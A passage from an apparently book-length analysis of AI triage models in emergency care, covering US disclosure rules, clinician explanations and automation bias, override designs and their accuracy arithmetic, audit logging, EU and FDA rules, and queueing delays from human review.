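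An accurate label can also be wrong for a particular hospital. Michigan and Emory needed very different threshold scores for Epic's second model, so no single national label could have given both the right threshold.

### The US rule on source attributes

In January 2024, a US government rule known as HTI-1 made similar information a condition of certifying health-record software. The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the health department that runs the certification programme. Almost all US hospitals use certified software, partly because Medicare payments depend on it.

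The rule covers what ONC calls predictive decision support interventions. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition, which includes any technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce an output such as a prediction, classification or recommendation. A triage model in a certified record fits this definition. Developers did not have to offer such tools, but those who did had to supply facts about them, called source attributes.

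HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of these attributes, including the tool's developer and funding, its output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of its training and test data, and whether it uses certain demographic or social data. Developers had to provide this information in plain language by the end of 2024. They could display it directly, put it behind a further click or link to it elsewhere.

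The attributes in that list all describe the tool, so they would not have revealed the missing oxygen reading. Because a link was enough, a developer could comply with the rule without putting anything on the triage screen. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and software developers, which suggests ONC did not expect clinicians to come across the information otherwise.

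ONC has since reversed the policy. In the Federal Register (2025), it proposed another rule, HTI-5, to remove all the source-attribute requirements and developers' duty to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged. ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC removed only 14 of the 34 certification criteria it had proposed to remove, but did end the source-attribute requirements. These stay in force until 28 December 2026.

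### Whether anyone read the attributes

ONC gave several reasons for proposing the change. Developers had complained of the cost and of competing with technology companies that the rule did not cover, and a new executive order called for fewer restrictions on AI. ONC also argued that the notes had not worked. Certified software with source attributes had been available since the start of 2025, yet ONC knew of no public evidence that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. It had earlier estimated that the policy would save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to better sepsis models, but it now said it had found no published research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI.

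This is weak evidence that nobody read the attributes. ONC did not report how often people opened them, and hospitals had had them for less than a year. The developers who told ONC that most clinical users lack the time or technical background for this information were also paying to supply it. They are well placed to find out whether people read it, because software can log each time a user opens a link.

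Such a count could make a useful label look almost unused. Suppose a hospital with 60,000 emergency visits a year has a five-person committee, and each member reads the triage model's label twice a year. That makes ten readings for 60,000 predictions, but one of those readings might have stopped the hospital from installing a model that nobody had tested on patients like its own. The share of patients for whom someone reads the note is a much better measure for a prediction note, because the note's contents differ from one patient to the next.

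Still, few triage staff probably read model labels during a shift. The Australian intensive-care clinicians interviewed in 2026 often wanted explanations that were concise and optional, and a page behind a link is optional but seldom concise. In one Canadian emergency department, triage physicians typically saw 12 to 15 patients an hour, or one every four to five minutes. Reading a label for two minutes would take 40% to 50% of the time for one patient.

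### Explanations that clinicians preferred

Clinicians tend to say they want to know how a model reached its answer. Diprose, Buist and colleagues (2020), in *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator*, surveyed 170 physicians about a patient who posed a diagnostic dilemma. The physicians saw three versions of a risk calculator's output, one with no explanation and two that used different methods to show what had driven the result. Most (88%) preferred an output with an explanation, but no method of explanation had a greater influence on what they intended to do.

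Physicians who felt they understood an output were also more likely to trust it. That would be a problem if a wrong answer came with a clear explanation, a case the survey did not test. Only 13% of the physicians contacted completed the survey, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

Before their work on deferral, Jabbour and colleagues did test wrong answers. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the predictions they saw came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

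| Change in accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians lost eleven points when they used the biased model. Explanations recovered about two of those points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The highlighted areas could show that the model was relying on something irrelevant, but the clinician had to notice this, understand what it meant and then reject a plausible diagnosis.

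Later findings are no more encouraging. In the melanoma experiment, explanations did not visibly help clinicians reject the AI's errors. Staff in Leiden cared less about the factors behind a prediction once they had used the dashboard.

These results count against explanations of a model's reasoning, but they are less relevant to a list of missing inputs, which none of these studies tested. A nurse can act on the words "oxygen saturation missing" just by measuring it, whereas a clinician has to judge whether the model used the right part of a highlighted X-ray to learn anything from the highlighting.

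### Advice with unknown inputs at a triage desk

*Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, a 2022 study by Sibbald, Abdulla and colleagues, shows how not knowing a program's inputs can affect physicians' trust in it at triage. The study included 13 emergency physicians at the Canadian department where triage moved fast. A researcher typed the triage nurse's notes into Isabel, a program that lists possible diagnoses and marks the life-threatening ones. Each physician saw the list on a tablet before meeting each patient and gave an interview at the end of the shift.

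Many of the physicians wanted to know how the program produced its lists, and some wanted evidence that it reduced errors. In practice, they judged it largely by whether its suggestions seemed sensible. One physician objected that it had suggested intestinal ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to the bowel, for a 25-year-old with abdominal pain. The physician argued that staff would have recognised such a patient within seconds and sent them straight to the resuscitation area.

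The program had only the triage nurse's brief notes, and Sibbald and colleagues found that the physicians did not readily realise this. The physicians sometimes thought poorly of the program when a patient had described the symptoms badly or had not mentioned an important illness. A short note such as "based on the triage nurse's notes only: age 25, abdominal pain" would have let them judge the list more fairly. It might also have prompted a physician to add a missing illness and run the program again.

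Clinicians who don't expect to need a tool's advice have little reason to read a note about where that advice comes from. All 13 physicians could imagine the program helping someone else, such as a less experienced colleague, but most saw no benefit for themselves.

The physicians also opposed storing the program's suggestions in the patient's record because they feared that lawyers would use a rejected suggestion against them if the patient came to harm. Leaving the suggestions out conflicts with the purpose of an adviser note. If the record keeps only the final level, a later reader can't tell whether a nurse chose it independently or accepted it from software. A hospital could partly solve this problem by recording that a nurse saw a recommendation before choosing the level, without storing the recommendation itself.

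### Advice labelled as human or machine

A note saying who or what gave the advice might also affect how much weight clinicians give it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say*. Physicians looked at chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of which was wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system.

Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from AI, but physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice made both groups' diagnoses less accurate, regardless of the label.

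A note about where a prediction comes from is more useful when it shows that nobody has checked a recommendation, or that two apparently separate opinions have the same origin, than when it only says that the advice comes from software. Knowing that advice comes from software doesn't help a clinician judge whether it is right for this patient or repeats what she already knows. General suspicion of machines doesn't protect her much either, because clinicians can give an AI too little weight and still count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did.

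### Language models that cite guidelines and past cases

A language model that relies only on what it learned in training may support its advice by quoting a guideline rule that doesn't exist. Retrieval partly addresses this problem by searching a collection of documents before the model answers and giving it the most relevant passages, which the screen can then display.

Wong and Wong built such a system for triage in Hong Kong. It retrieves sections of the local triage guidelines and similar cases from a database of 3,000 earlier visits. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then assigns one of five triage levels. They tested the system on 236 visits to one hospital, and treated as correct the level that senior triage nurses had agreed on without seeing the level originally assigned.

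| | Model alone | Model with retrieved sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 54.2% | 80.2% |
| Over-triage | 28.8% | 12.7% |
| Under-triage | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The last two rows treat levels 1 and 2 as one group and levels 4 and 5 as another, so they leave out smaller errors. The sources clearly helped the model, but Wong and Wong didn't test whether they help nurses. The study used old records, and no nurse read the retrieved passages while deciding about a patient.

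Even with its sources, the model gave the wrong triage level for about 47 of the 236 patients. In a working department, each of those errors could appear next to a genuine passage from the official guidelines. The nurse would have to notice that the passage does not fit the patient or does not support the level. This is easiest when the passage contains a definite rule, such as a limit for oxygen saturation, which she can compare with the patient's reading in a few seconds.

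A similar past case is harder to check. The database contained only what nurses had entered at triage, so a cited case would not show whether that patient later deteriorated. If the earlier nurse chose the wrong level, the citation would make the mistake look like a precedent. Providers in the strep throat experiment agreed with the AI most often when it showed them similar cases, but that AI was never wrong, so nobody knows whether similar cases would be as persuasive in support of a wrong answer.

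Only 94 of the 3,000 stored visits were in the most urgent category, so the most similar case on file for an unusual patient in that group may not be very similar. A citation should therefore show both what the two patients share and how they differ, for example "same complaint and age group, but normal blood pressure".

### Notes for the bedside and notes for the purchaser

A note is most likely to change a triage decision if it is about the patient being triaged and points to something the nurse can do within a minute or so. A note about a missing or old vital sign meets both conditions, as does one citing a guideline rule that the nurse can compare with a reading. A list of contributing factors is about the patient but often gives the nurse nothing to do. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, because the experiments on explanations did not show triage nurses which inputs were missing.

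Most of a model label fails both conditions, but software can show one line of it at the bedside when that line applies. If nobody has tested a model on patients under 18, the system can check each patient's age and display "This patient is 16. The model has not been tested under 18" only for the few patients concerned. The nurse is more likely to notice a warning that appears rarely than one that appears beside every recommendation. For some limits, withholding the prediction may be better than showing a warning.

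The rest of the label is for the people who buy, approve and monitor the model. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, a 2026 opinion article by Kelly, argues that explanations encourage clinicians to engage with a model, but that evidence of its performance should determine whether a hospital uses it. Kelly proposes that developers make explicit promises about a model's calibration, its performance in different groups of patients, and how it behaves with unfamiliar ones. Each promise would come with the evidence it requires, someone to check it and a definition of a breach, such as a statistically significant rise in calibration error after the hospital starts using the model.

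Kelly means a professional agreement, not a legal one, but US hospitals may now need to write such promises into their purchase contracts. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected to HTI-5 because it leaves them to vet AI tools without standard disclosures. ONC may return to the subject in its next rule. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers may still have duties under customer contracts, nondiscrimination laws and, for some products, Food and Drug Administration rules.

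A large hospital with its own analysts can demand the information and check it, while a small one needs it just as much but may have to accept what the vendor offers. In the hypothetical hospital whose model predicted far too many intensive-care admissions, a contract could have required the vendor to recalibrate the model once the hospital reported the gap between predicted and actual admissions. Someone would have had to compare thousands of predictions with their outcomes to find that gap, because nurses could not have detected it from their screens, however carefully they read them.

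## When clinicians override the model

If a patient's oxygen saturation is missing and a nurse measures it at 88%, she should be able to enter level 2 even if the software recommends level 3. The override path, meaning the steps a clinician takes to record something other than the recommendation, determines how easily she can do this and what the record then shows.

### Four override paths

| Design | What the nurse does | What the record holds | Likely effect |
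|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Enters a level herself, with the recommendation beside it | Both levels | Overriding takes no more effort than agreeing |
| Pre-filled default | Changes the recommended level or leaves it in the field | A final level, which may only mean that nobody changed it | Fewer overrides, good and bad |
| Required reason | Gives a reason before she can save a different level | Both levels and a reason | Fewer overrides, especially those based on a hunch |
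| Second sign-off | Asks a colleague to approve the change | Both levels and two names | Fewer overrides, and a wait for the colleague |

The last column follows from the effort each design adds, not from a trial that compared them. TriageGO is a free-choice system.

Real systems often mix the designs. Dutch telephone nurses use the Netherlands Triage Standard, which uses fixed rules instead of a trained model. The nurse picks one of 56 main complaints and enters the caller's answers, and the tool fills in an urgency from U0 (resuscitation) to U5 (telephone advice). *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2020) explains that nurses can change that urgency, often after consulting the supervising general practitioner. They are supposed to give a reason but can skip it.

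When the researchers listened to recordings of these calls, they found that a pre-filled default could stay in the record after the nurse had overruled it. For example, a nurse might tell the caller that she was sending an ambulance immediately, while the record still showed U3, which means help within three hours. In about 20% of calls, the nurse had clearly overruled the tool but the final urgency was unclear, so three general practitioners had to work it out from the recordings. An audit of the written records alone would have counted many of these calls as agreement with the tool.

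A hospital can also allow overrides in only one direction. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* describes a South African scale on which ambulance staff can move a patient to a more urgent category if he seems sicker than his score indicates. If staff can only move patients up, they can't cause under-triage by overriding, but they also can't correct over-triage.

### How selective overrides have to be

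Let a be the share of the model's outputs that are right, h the share of wrong outputs that the nurse overrides, and g the share of right outputs that she overrides. Suppose for now that there are only two possible answers, so an override turns a wrong output into a right one and a right one into a wrong one. The final accuracy is then

a(1 − g) + (1 − a)h.

Overriding improves on the model alone only if

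h(1 − a) > g × a.

With a = 85%, the model is right about 850 of 1,000 patients and wrong about 150. A nurse who overrides 60% of the errors corrects 90 of them. If she also overrides 20% of the right outputs, she introduces 170 new errors, and the final accuracy is 77%, eight points lower than if she had accepted every output. If she overrides only 5% of the right outputs, she introduces about 43 new errors, and the final accuracy is about 90%.

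When a model is more accurate, a nurse who overrides it has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. The table shows the results if the nurse always catches 60% of the model's errors.

| Model accuracy | Share of right outputs she can override before she does net harm | Final accuracy if she overrides 10% of right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26% | 81% |
| 85% | 11% | 85.5% |
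| 95% | 3% | 88.5% |

The nurse in the last column has the same habits in every row, but she raises the weakest model's result by 11 points and lowers the strongest model's by 6.5. A hospital that installs a much better version of its model should therefore tell staff, because the doubts that helped with the old version may now do harm.

The test is harder to pass with five triage levels, because a nurse who rejects a wrong level may choose another wrong one. If she does this in a quarter of her corrections, the number of corrected errors in the example falls from 90 to about 68.

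However, the formula counts every error equally. Suppose all the overrides in the 77% example move patients up, so the nurse correctly upgrades 90 under-triaged patients and over-triages 170 others, fewer than two needless upgrades for each correct one. A department that considers under-triage nine times as bad as over-triage should welcome her overrides, even though she is less accurate than the model.

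The arithmetic also shows when obstacles to overriding make sense. Suppose that requiring a reason discourages a quarter of all overrides, right and wrong alike. The nurse who reached 77% would rise to 79%, and the one who reached 90% would fall to just under 89%. An obstacle that discourages the same share of good and bad overrides only moves accuracy towards the model's own. To do better, it has to discourage a larger share of the bad ones, for example by requiring a reason only when a nurse lowers a patient's priority.

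### How well clinicians recognise wrong advice

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants, and concluded that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that the reviewers counted on this question. Clinicians did recognise some of the errors, since they followed wrong recommendations less often than right ones and tended to be less confident after wrong advice.

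The melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues shows how both findings can be true. When clinicians saw only the AI's diagnosis, they overrode 37% of its wrong answers and about 20% of its right ones, the second figure being estimated from the AI's accuracy and their overall agreement with it. They were nearly twice as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But because the AI was right 81% of the time, they needed to be more than four times as likely for their overrides to improve accuracy. The formula gives a final accuracy of 72%, close to the 72.3% they achieved.

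Experts are generally less willing than non-experts to accept a model's advice. In two of the reviewed studies, this protected them from wrong recommendations, but it can also lead them to reject correct ones. Their reluctance is useful only if they are more accurate than the model on the cases where they disagree with it. Of the 17 studies that compared how much AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts, nine found similar gains for both, six found larger gains for non-experts, and two found larger gains for experts.

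Triage staff are largely missing from this evidence. Only three of the 45 studies recruited nurses, three concerned triage or risk assessment, and two took place in working clinical settings. In one study, a time limit made clinicians' diagnoses worse when they worked alone, but not when they had AI advice. That result is encouraging for crowded departments, as long as the advice is right.

A 2023 mammography experiment shows how much wrong advice can influence radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

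| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers controlled both the wrong suggestions and the run of correct ones before them, so these percentages don't predict how often radiologists would follow a real product's mistakes.

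### Physicians trained to question a chatbot

Training in how to evaluate AI critically did not fully protect physicians in Pakistan from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

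Physicians who received only error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received erroneous recommendations in three cases. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from those three cases, it averaged about 28 points on them. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

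Both groups had the same training, so the trial can't show whether training reduced the harm. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

A later trial with a similar design tried to help physicians notice the errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another preprint, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

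The colours shown to the Swedish dispatchers reflected the model's confidence and made little difference to them, whereas the physicians' traffic light worked more like a second opinion. The physicians were also studying written cases, with no ambulance waiting for their decision.

The traffic light may work less well on real errors. Researchers had planted the mistakes, so the other language models had no particular reason to share them. When a model errs because a case is misleading or the notes are incomplete, the others may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green. Half of the advice in the study was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. With a more accurate model, warnings about right answers would matter more, for the same reason that needless overrides do.

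The form of an explanation can also affect whether clinicians override a model. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, an article in the trade outlet HealthManagement.org, describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists received advice from a language model. The radiologists relied on the advice more appropriately when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, even though that format is familiar to radiologists.

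Evidence from ordinary practice is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier could not distinguish notes physicians wrote with the chatbot's help from those written without it, which is evidence against physicians copying the chatbot's output wholesale. But similar notes don't show that physicians would have caught an error in the chatbot's assessment.

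### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The Copenhagen ambulance service tested how dispatchers override a model during real emergencies (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). The model analysed the audio of emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. The dispatcher, a nurse or a paramedic, could ignore the alert or act on it by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

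The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the model had correctly detected a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The result is weaker evidence against the alert than it seems. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of about ten percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The data are compatible with a slight loss or a gain of nearly seven points, and with anything in between. Dispatchers failed to act on a correct alert in only 22 calls. In most of the others, they would probably have recognised the arrest without help.

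Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, since about 82% were false. Accuracy is a poor way to judge these overrides, because a dispatcher who ignored every alert would have been right about four times in five, even though some patients would have died as a result.

If dispatchers in both groups had seen and heeded every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more full cardiac-arrest responses to patients who weren't in arrest, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. The total number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%. Many people would accept these extra responses for a chance to start resuscitation, at least while enough ambulances are free. Dispatchers who judge one call at a time are poorly placed to make this trade-off, so the service would do better to decide it in advance.

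### Why a raw override rate misleads

A hospital can learn little about the quality of its staff or its model from how often staff override the model. Two Dutch studies of the Netherlands Triage Standard show why. Erkelens and colleagues studied calls about suspected stroke from 2014 to 2016. Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, studied calls from 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic. Both studies compared the urgency the tool assigned, and the final urgency, with the patient's eventual diagnosis.

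| | Suspected stroke | Shortness of breath |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,269 | 1,833 |
| Overridden | 541 (43%) | 553 (30%) |
| Moved up / moved down | 364 / 177 | 228 / 325 |
| Sensitivity, tool alone | 72% | 56% |
| Sensitivity, after overrides | 86% | 54% |
| Specificity, tool alone | 48% | 61% |
| Specificity, after overrides | 40% | 65% |

By these figures, nurses' overrides raised the number of correctly classified patients by roughly 50 in the stroke study and 60 in the other. The net gain was about one patient for every ten overrides in both studies, although the higher override rate for strokes, on its own, suggests that nurses had more trouble with the tool's advice there. Many overrides, such as changes from U2 to U1, did not move a patient between the high-urgency and low-urgency groups, and others cancelled each other out.

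The overrides had very different effects in the two sets of calls. In the stroke calls, about 100 more patients with a stroke or another dangerous condition received an adequate urgency, while about 45 others received a high urgency they didn't need. In the breathlessness calls, about 60 patients without a dangerous condition avoided a needless high urgency, while five more patients with a dangerous condition were missed. The increase of five could easily be due to chance. But if it was real, those overrides did more harm than good by the standard of a service that considers a missed case 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

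A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because nurses may have learned when to trust the model, the model may have improved, or nurses may have stopped checking it. The fall doesn't show that the nurses were right, and high agreement with TriageGO likewise doesn't show that the tool helped.

### What a log needs

To tell good overrides from bad ones, reviewers need to reconstruct what the model and the nurse each knew at the time.

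| Entry | What reviewers can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Recommended level, risk estimate, model version and time | What the nurse saw, if the model has since changed |
| Inputs the model had at that moment | Whether the nurse corrected the model or had a newer blood pressure |
| Level the nurse acted on | Whether an unchanged default hides an override, as in the Dutch calls |
| Reason, and anyone she consulted | Whether she saw something the model has no data on |
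| Correct level, judged later by experts | Who was right |

The experts should not see which level came from the model and which from the nurse, because they may be as prone to automation bias as anyone else. They should also judge the patient by what staff could have known at triage, not by the outcome, which the override may have changed.

Reviewing only the overrides shows how many were justified, but not how many errors the nurses accepted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, a study of medication alerts, offers a practical method. It randomly sampled records from each of several groups, judged both the alert and the physician's response, and measured how well the reviewers agreed.

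At triage, recommendations could be grouped by whether nurses overrode or accepted them. Suppose nurses override 130 of 1,000 recommendations, and the experts find that 90 of those were wrong and 40 were right. The experts then review 100 of the 870 accepted recommendations and find seven errors, which suggests about 61 errors among all 870. The two rates the formula needs are therefore the share of errors the nurses caught, about 90 of 151 (60%), and the share of right recommendations they overrode, 40 of about 849 (5%).

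The sample of 100 is small, however. Seven errors in 100 records are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, so the share of errors caught could be from 43% to 78%. With 400 records and 28 errors, the range narrows to about 51% to 69%. A hospital can reach 400 records by reviewing a few dozen accepted recommendations every month. This is more informative than counting every override on a dashboard without checking whether the clinician or the model was right.

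### Whether nurses feel safe to disagree

A log can also change the behaviour it records. A nurse who expects managers to use it against her may stop overriding the model, or may do so only when she can point to an abnormal number. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals about this kind of concern. All had used the same AI triage system for at least three months. The system recommends a triage level, which the nurse can accept, question or override, but she remains responsible for the decision.

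In the survey, psychological safety meant feeling able to use, question or override the recommendations, or report concerns about them, without fear of blame. With other factors held equal, nurses who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety had attitudes towards the system that were 0.40 standard deviations more favourable. The corresponding figures were 0.39 for being able to understand the system's reasons and 0.48 for how well the system fitted their work.

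Nurses with a better attitude were also more willing to keep using the system. This link seemed weaker among nurses who worried more about clinical errors, unclear law and their own accountability, but the estimated difference was small and its confidence interval included zero.

Jiang and colleagues surveyed nurses' intentions at a single point in time and did not measure overrides. Nurses may report feeling safe because they like the system. The survey also can't show whether nurses who feel safer override more often or make better overrides. The most useful implication is that nurses may be more willing to use a system when they are free to reject its advice, so a hospital that discourages overrides to increase use could reduce it instead.

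Nurses may also be unsure what their employer expects. In a Chinese interview study, *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, nurses understood the benefits and risks of AI triage but had only a vague idea of their own responsibilities under it.

### Override duties and liability

European Union law will require that people be able to override triage models. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists AI systems that triage emergency patients, classify emergency calls or set dispatch priorities as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

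These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI that comes under the Act through EU product-safety law, as many medical devices do. A hospital should ask its vendor which date applies to its triage model.

Free choice clearly fits Article 14, and a default that the nurse can change probably does too. A compulsory second sign-off is harder to reconcile with it if the nurse is in charge of oversight and a colleague can block her override. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems. It also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. A system could meet the override requirement even if most overrides made triage worse.

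Under US law, some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device, but only if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves and don't have to rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. A January 2026 revision made the guidance more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. But the FDA doubts that clinicians can properly review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is time-critical, so many triage models will probably still count as devices, even if the nurse can override them with one click. The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't prescribe an override path.

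None of these rules settles who is liable when a patient comes to harm. Negligence generally depends on whether a clinician acted as a reasonable colleague would have in the same situation. A nurse who accepted the software's level 4 for a visibly grey and sweating patient therefore has no automatic defence. Overriding the software is not automatically negligent either, even if it turns out to have been right. In the EU, a patient may also have a claim against the developer if the software was sold on or after 9 December 2026, because a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product.

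In the record, however, an override appears as a time-stamped decision by a named nurse against the software's advice, while an accepted recommendation looks routine. A nurse worried about a lawsuit therefore has some reason to accept advice she doubts. Jiang and colleagues suggest testing a "safe harbour" for nurses who follow hospital protocol in good faith when the AI's recommendation later proves wrong. It should also cover nurses who override in good faith and write down what they saw, because protecting only those who follow the software would give nurses another reason not to override.

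## The time that human review adds

Checking a recommendation takes a nurse time, whether she accepts or overrides it, and other patients are usually waiting. The delay depends on what the screen shows, who receives the output, and whether that person is free.

### Where the delay comes from

| Part of the delay | What takes the time | What mainly changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Waiting for data and for the next calculation | How often the system updates |
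| Noticing | The output is on a screen nobody is looking at | Where the output appears, and to whom |
| Reading | Taking in the level, number, range or note | The display |
| Deciding | Comparing the output with the patient | The display, experience, and any new measurement |
| Escalating | Finding someone with authority to act | Who receives the output, and what they may do alone |
| Queueing | Everyone who could act is busy | Staffing, arrivals, and the time each patient takes |

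The patient also waits while the model computes its output, although this happens before review and so isn't strictly part of it. At a triage desk, computing takes seconds. On a ward, a score that updates every 15 minutes reflects a new blood pressure reading after seven or eight minutes on average, and one that updates hourly does so after about 30 minutes.

Suppose a ward score updates every 15 minutes, so a change in a patient's condition waits 7.5 minutes on average to appear in it. A nurse notices the high score after ten minutes, reads it in ten seconds, checks the patient for two minutes and takes eight minutes to reach a physician, who arrives 20 minutes later. The total delay is about 48 minutes. A risk interval that tripled the reading time would add only 20 seconds, while sending the score to the nurse's phone might remove most of the ten minutes before she noticed it.

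A triage desk is different because the same nurse sees one patient after another. Any time she spends reading about one patient also delays everyone behind that patient.

### Thirty seconds at a busy triage desk

The simplest model of a queue has one nurse and one line. Let λ be the average number of patients who arrive per hour, and μ the average number she could triage per hour if she were never idle. The average time from a patient's arrival to the end of triage is

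W = 1/(μ − λ).

If eight patients arrive per hour and each takes six minutes to triage, μ is 10 and W is 30 minutes, made up of six minutes of triage and 24 of waiting.

If the screen also shows a risk interval and a note, and the nurse spends 30 seconds more on each patient, she can triage only 9.23 patients per hour and W rises to about 49 minutes. If she needs the extra 30 seconds for only one patient in five, the average triage takes 6.1 minutes and W is about 33 minutes.

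The effect is so large because the nurse had little time to spare. Eight patients at six minutes each occupy her for 48 minutes of every hour, leaving 12 minutes to work off a backlog. An extra half-minute per patient uses up four of those 12 minutes. The same half-minute has little effect when fewer patients arrive.

| Arrivals per hour | No extra time | 30 seconds more for one in five | 30 seconds more for everyone |
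|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 6 | 15 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 33 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 9 | 60 minutes | 72 minutes | 260 minutes |

Staffing has a much larger effect than the display. When two nurses share a line that receives eight patients per hour, the average time is about seven minutes without the extra reading and eight with it.

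A display can also save time. If a recommended level shortened each triage by 30 seconds, W would fall from 30 minutes to 21. In the Swedish dispatch trial, dispatchers typically sent an ambulance in about half the time when they saw the marking.

The formula assumes that patients arrive at random at a steady average rate, that the nurse sees them in order of arrival, and that nobody leaves before being seen. It also assumes that the queue has had time to settle and that triage times follow an exponential distribution, in which many are short and a few are very long. If every triage took exactly the same time, the extra 30 seconds would raise the average from 18 minutes to 28, rather than from 30 to 49.

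None of these assumptions holds in a real department. Arrivals rise and fall over the day, so the evening lull comes before the queue can reach its long-run average of 260 minutes. Nurses work faster or skip steps when the waiting room fills up, and they may well skip the note. Triage may not be the bottleneck. If every bed is full, a patient who leaves the triage desk 19 minutes later may still see a physician at the same time as before. Giving nurses more to read doesn't necessarily slow a department down, since stays became shorter after TriageGO was introduced, whatever the cause.

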